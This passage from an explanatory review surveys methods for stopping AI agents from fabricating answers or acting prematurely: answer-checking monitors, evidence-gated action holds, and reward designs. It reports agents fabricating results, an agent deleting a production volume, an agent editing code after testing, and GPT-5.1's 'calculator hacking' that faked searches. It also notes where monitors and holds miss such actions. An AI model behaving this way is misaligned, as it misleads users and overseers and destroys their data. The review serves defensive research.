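Kaynar and colleagues went further and had a monitor reject doubtful answers. In an early version, a language model decided whether each answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 hit wrong answers and 39 hit correct ones, so it was hardly better than rejecting at random from a mixed pile. They replaced most of that judgment with ordinary code:

- If the answer is a total, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved.
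- For other values, the code searches the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of its main values appears there.
- If the answer contains nothing that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
- A language model examines only what is left, and only to decide whether the agent answered the question that the user asked.

After a rejection, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise. This makes a mistaken rejection less harmful. The monitor also uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to watch the agent after the first visible error and suggest corrections. Here are the results for 2,100 runs with faulty tools:

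| Set-up | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Monitor without the final language-model stage | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

The monitor made 6.4 extra model calls per run on average, while the agent took 11 steps. At most one call per run checked the final answer, and the rest checked the agent's steps.

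Sonnet was stronger than any of the four agents it watched, so some of the gain may come from its advice and not from verification. The results fit this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 19% correct to 39%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two strongest agents, fell by 5.7 points. Haiku's fabrication rate also fell, by 6.9 points, which may be worth the drop in accuracy if a false answer does more harm than no answer.

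The monitor helped least when tools returned incomplete data, which was also when agents fabricated most. It reduced fabrication in these cases only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In one case, a file read returned half the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent had added those rows correctly, so recalculating the sum would have given the same wrong total. The monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data. Catching the mistake would require checking the data itself, such as by comparing the number of rows returned with the number in the file.

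### Holding an action until the evidence exists

Rejecting a final answer comes too late to prevent a deletion, and the monitor's suggestions during a run don't stop the agent from acting. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ECLoop, a program that sits between a coding agent and the code it is working on. At the start of a task, a language model reads the problem and lists what the agent should look at before it edits or submits anything. For example, the agent might have to read every function that calls the one it is about to edit.

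ECLoop translates each condition into a check that ordinary software can run on the trajectory, and drops any condition it can't translate. The agent can read, search and run diagnostics freely. If it tries to edit or submit too early, ECLoop holds the action and lists what is missing. ECLoop checks the conditions against the recorded tool calls, so the agent can't satisfy one by saying that it has looked.

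They tested it on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, with two models and two scaffolds:

| Model and scaffold | Bugs fixed | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2% → 68.0% | −12.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8% → 80.6% | −6.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, Codex CLI | 40.4% → 50.8% | −5.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Codex CLI | 74.8% → 79.8% | −1.4% |

The agents fixed more bugs and used less text, even counting the text used to write the conditions. Xu and colleagues attribute the reduction in text to fewer unproductive early edits. By contrast, having each model review and revise its own finished patch lowered its score by 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.8 for MiniMax.

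On a sample of 100 bugs, GPT-5-mini fixed 68 with the full ECLoop system, 58 when ECLoop listed the missing evidence but never held an action, and 63 when it held actions but didn't show the list as the agent worked. The sample is small, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that telling the agent what to check was not enough on its own. ECLoop also uses a map of which functions call which others, so part of its benefit may come from pointing the agent to relevant code.

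ECLoop would need two changes for the shop. It lets an action through after holding it three times, and it records which conditions remain unmet. That is reasonable for a code edit that someone can undo, but for a database deletion, a person should decide after the third refusal. ECLoop also usually requires only that the agent has looked at something, whatever it found. The shop should require that the query returned "test", because otherwise an agent that read "production" could still go ahead.

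A hold also covers only the actions that it recognizes. The agent at PocketOS deleted its volume with a web request to the hosting company, so software that checked only for database commands would not have detected it. In these tests, the same model wrote the conditions and did the work, so the conditions might omit a danger that it also overlooked while working. Xu and colleagues suggest using a stronger or independent model to write the conditions. For a familiar danger such as deletion, the developers can write the condition themselves.

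Similar software can control what an agent reports. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent mark its work as "tested" or "done" only if there is fresh evidence that a program can check. The evidence must be fresh because an agent may change the code after testing it, as Claude did in one of the sessions Anthropic described.

An evidence requirement can also help an agent decide when to stop looking. *AgentLoop* (2026) breaks a request into "slots", one for each thing the answer requires. If a slot lacks evidence, the agent may call another tool. If the evidence is sufficient but the answer is incomplete, the agent writes the answer. If both are complete, it stops.

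### Rewarding checks without getting empty ones

Training could make an agent check without extra software while it runs. Earlier experiments found that suitable rewards can make search agents better calibrated, and that penalizing tool calls makes agents use fewer of them. It is harder to reward useful checks without also rewarding actions that only look like checks.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. In a post quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI attributes this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and says calculator hacking accounted for most of the model's deceptive behavior after release.

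The problem persisted in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues had predicted from simulated conversations that the model would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, or about one response in 2,800. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and real use, and suspect that the main difference was the software that generated the simulated responses. The rate is still low, but in these cases a user who saw that the model had used its browser would have been wrong to find that reassuring.

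A bonus for tool use can produce pointless calls. Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time from memory and 99% of the time after a proper search. A right answer scores 1, and the penalty for delay is 0.06 for a proper search and 0.01 for a pointless call.

| What the model does | Average reward | With a bonus of 0.10 for using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | 0.95 | 0.95 |
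| Makes a pointless call, then answers from memory | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Searches properly | 0.93 | 1.03 |

The bonus makes answering without the tool the worst choice, but the pointless call still scores higher than the proper search. A larger bonus wouldn't change this, because both kinds of call earn it. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would make the proper search the best choice even without a bonus, with an average of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for memory and 0.89 for the pointless call. It is safer to reward what a check achieves than to reward the call itself.

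An agent can also ask its user for confirmation it doesn't need. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" alongside "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", and classes both as deceptive behaviors that GPT-5.1 had shown. If a user has already approved a clearly identified deletion, asking her again wastes her time and gives the agent no new information.

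But a developer who trains against unnecessary questions should have the grader judge each question by what the agent knew when it asked. Suppose the shop's agent asks whether `orders_test` is really the test database, and the developer says yes 95% of the time. A grader that called a question unnecessary whenever the answer was yes would penalize 95% of these questions, even though asking is valuable on average because of the other 5%.

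OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 in a set of health conversations. This made it more precise when it already had enough information, but worse at asking when something might be missing. Its overall score on this part of the test still rose from 94.5% to 96.6%, so the loss isn't visible in the average. OpenAI doesn't say that training against unnecessary confirmations caused the change.

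OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to follow a confirmation policy that developers can put in its instructions when it operates a computer, in addition to OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions. The shop's developers could then require confirmation for deletions but not for reading files, without retraining the model. This lets developers have the model ask more often when the stakes are higher, but it works only if the model follows the policy.

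### Which remedy fits which cause?

An agent may delete the wrong database because it is sure it has the right one, or because it doesn't act on a sign of danger. A remedy that works well for one fault can work badly for the other.

| Remedy | The agent is wrongly sure | The agent has the warning but doesn't act |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Helps only if it names something the agent missed | Can help, if the agent responds to it |
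| Calculated value of a check | Helps if listing alternatives reveals the mistake | Helps if software carries out the result |
| Outside scores | Supply evidence that the agent lacks | Help only if the agent uses them |
| Hold on the action | Helps if the condition covers the danger | Helps, because the agent can't simply proceed |
| Training | Rewards for accurate confidence | Rewards for better results in cases where the check matters |

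A wrongly confident agent needs information from outside its own judgment. If it only reflects, or calculates using its own probabilities, it may repeat the original mistake. A verifier, a record of past errors or a condition written by the developers can contradict its judgment.

More information helps an agent less when it already has the warning. Chen and colleagues' agents nearly always had enough evidence to stop, and repeating that evidence prompted many more of them to ask for help. Qwen3-8B was given useful scores but did worse until it had practiced using them. Cheng and colleagues got large improvements by forcing models to follow a probe of their own hidden states, which added no new facts about the question. The surest remedy for such an agent is to make the decision for it.

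Developers often won't know which fault an agent has, but they don't need to know if the danger is serious and they can describe it in advance. A rule that blocks the deletion until the settings query returns "test" works for both kinds of agent and adds about a second. Such a rule is much harder to write for a research question or an unfamiliar codebase, where nobody knows beforehand which fact will matter. The agent or a second model then has to work out what to check, and its blind spots can again lead to missed checks.
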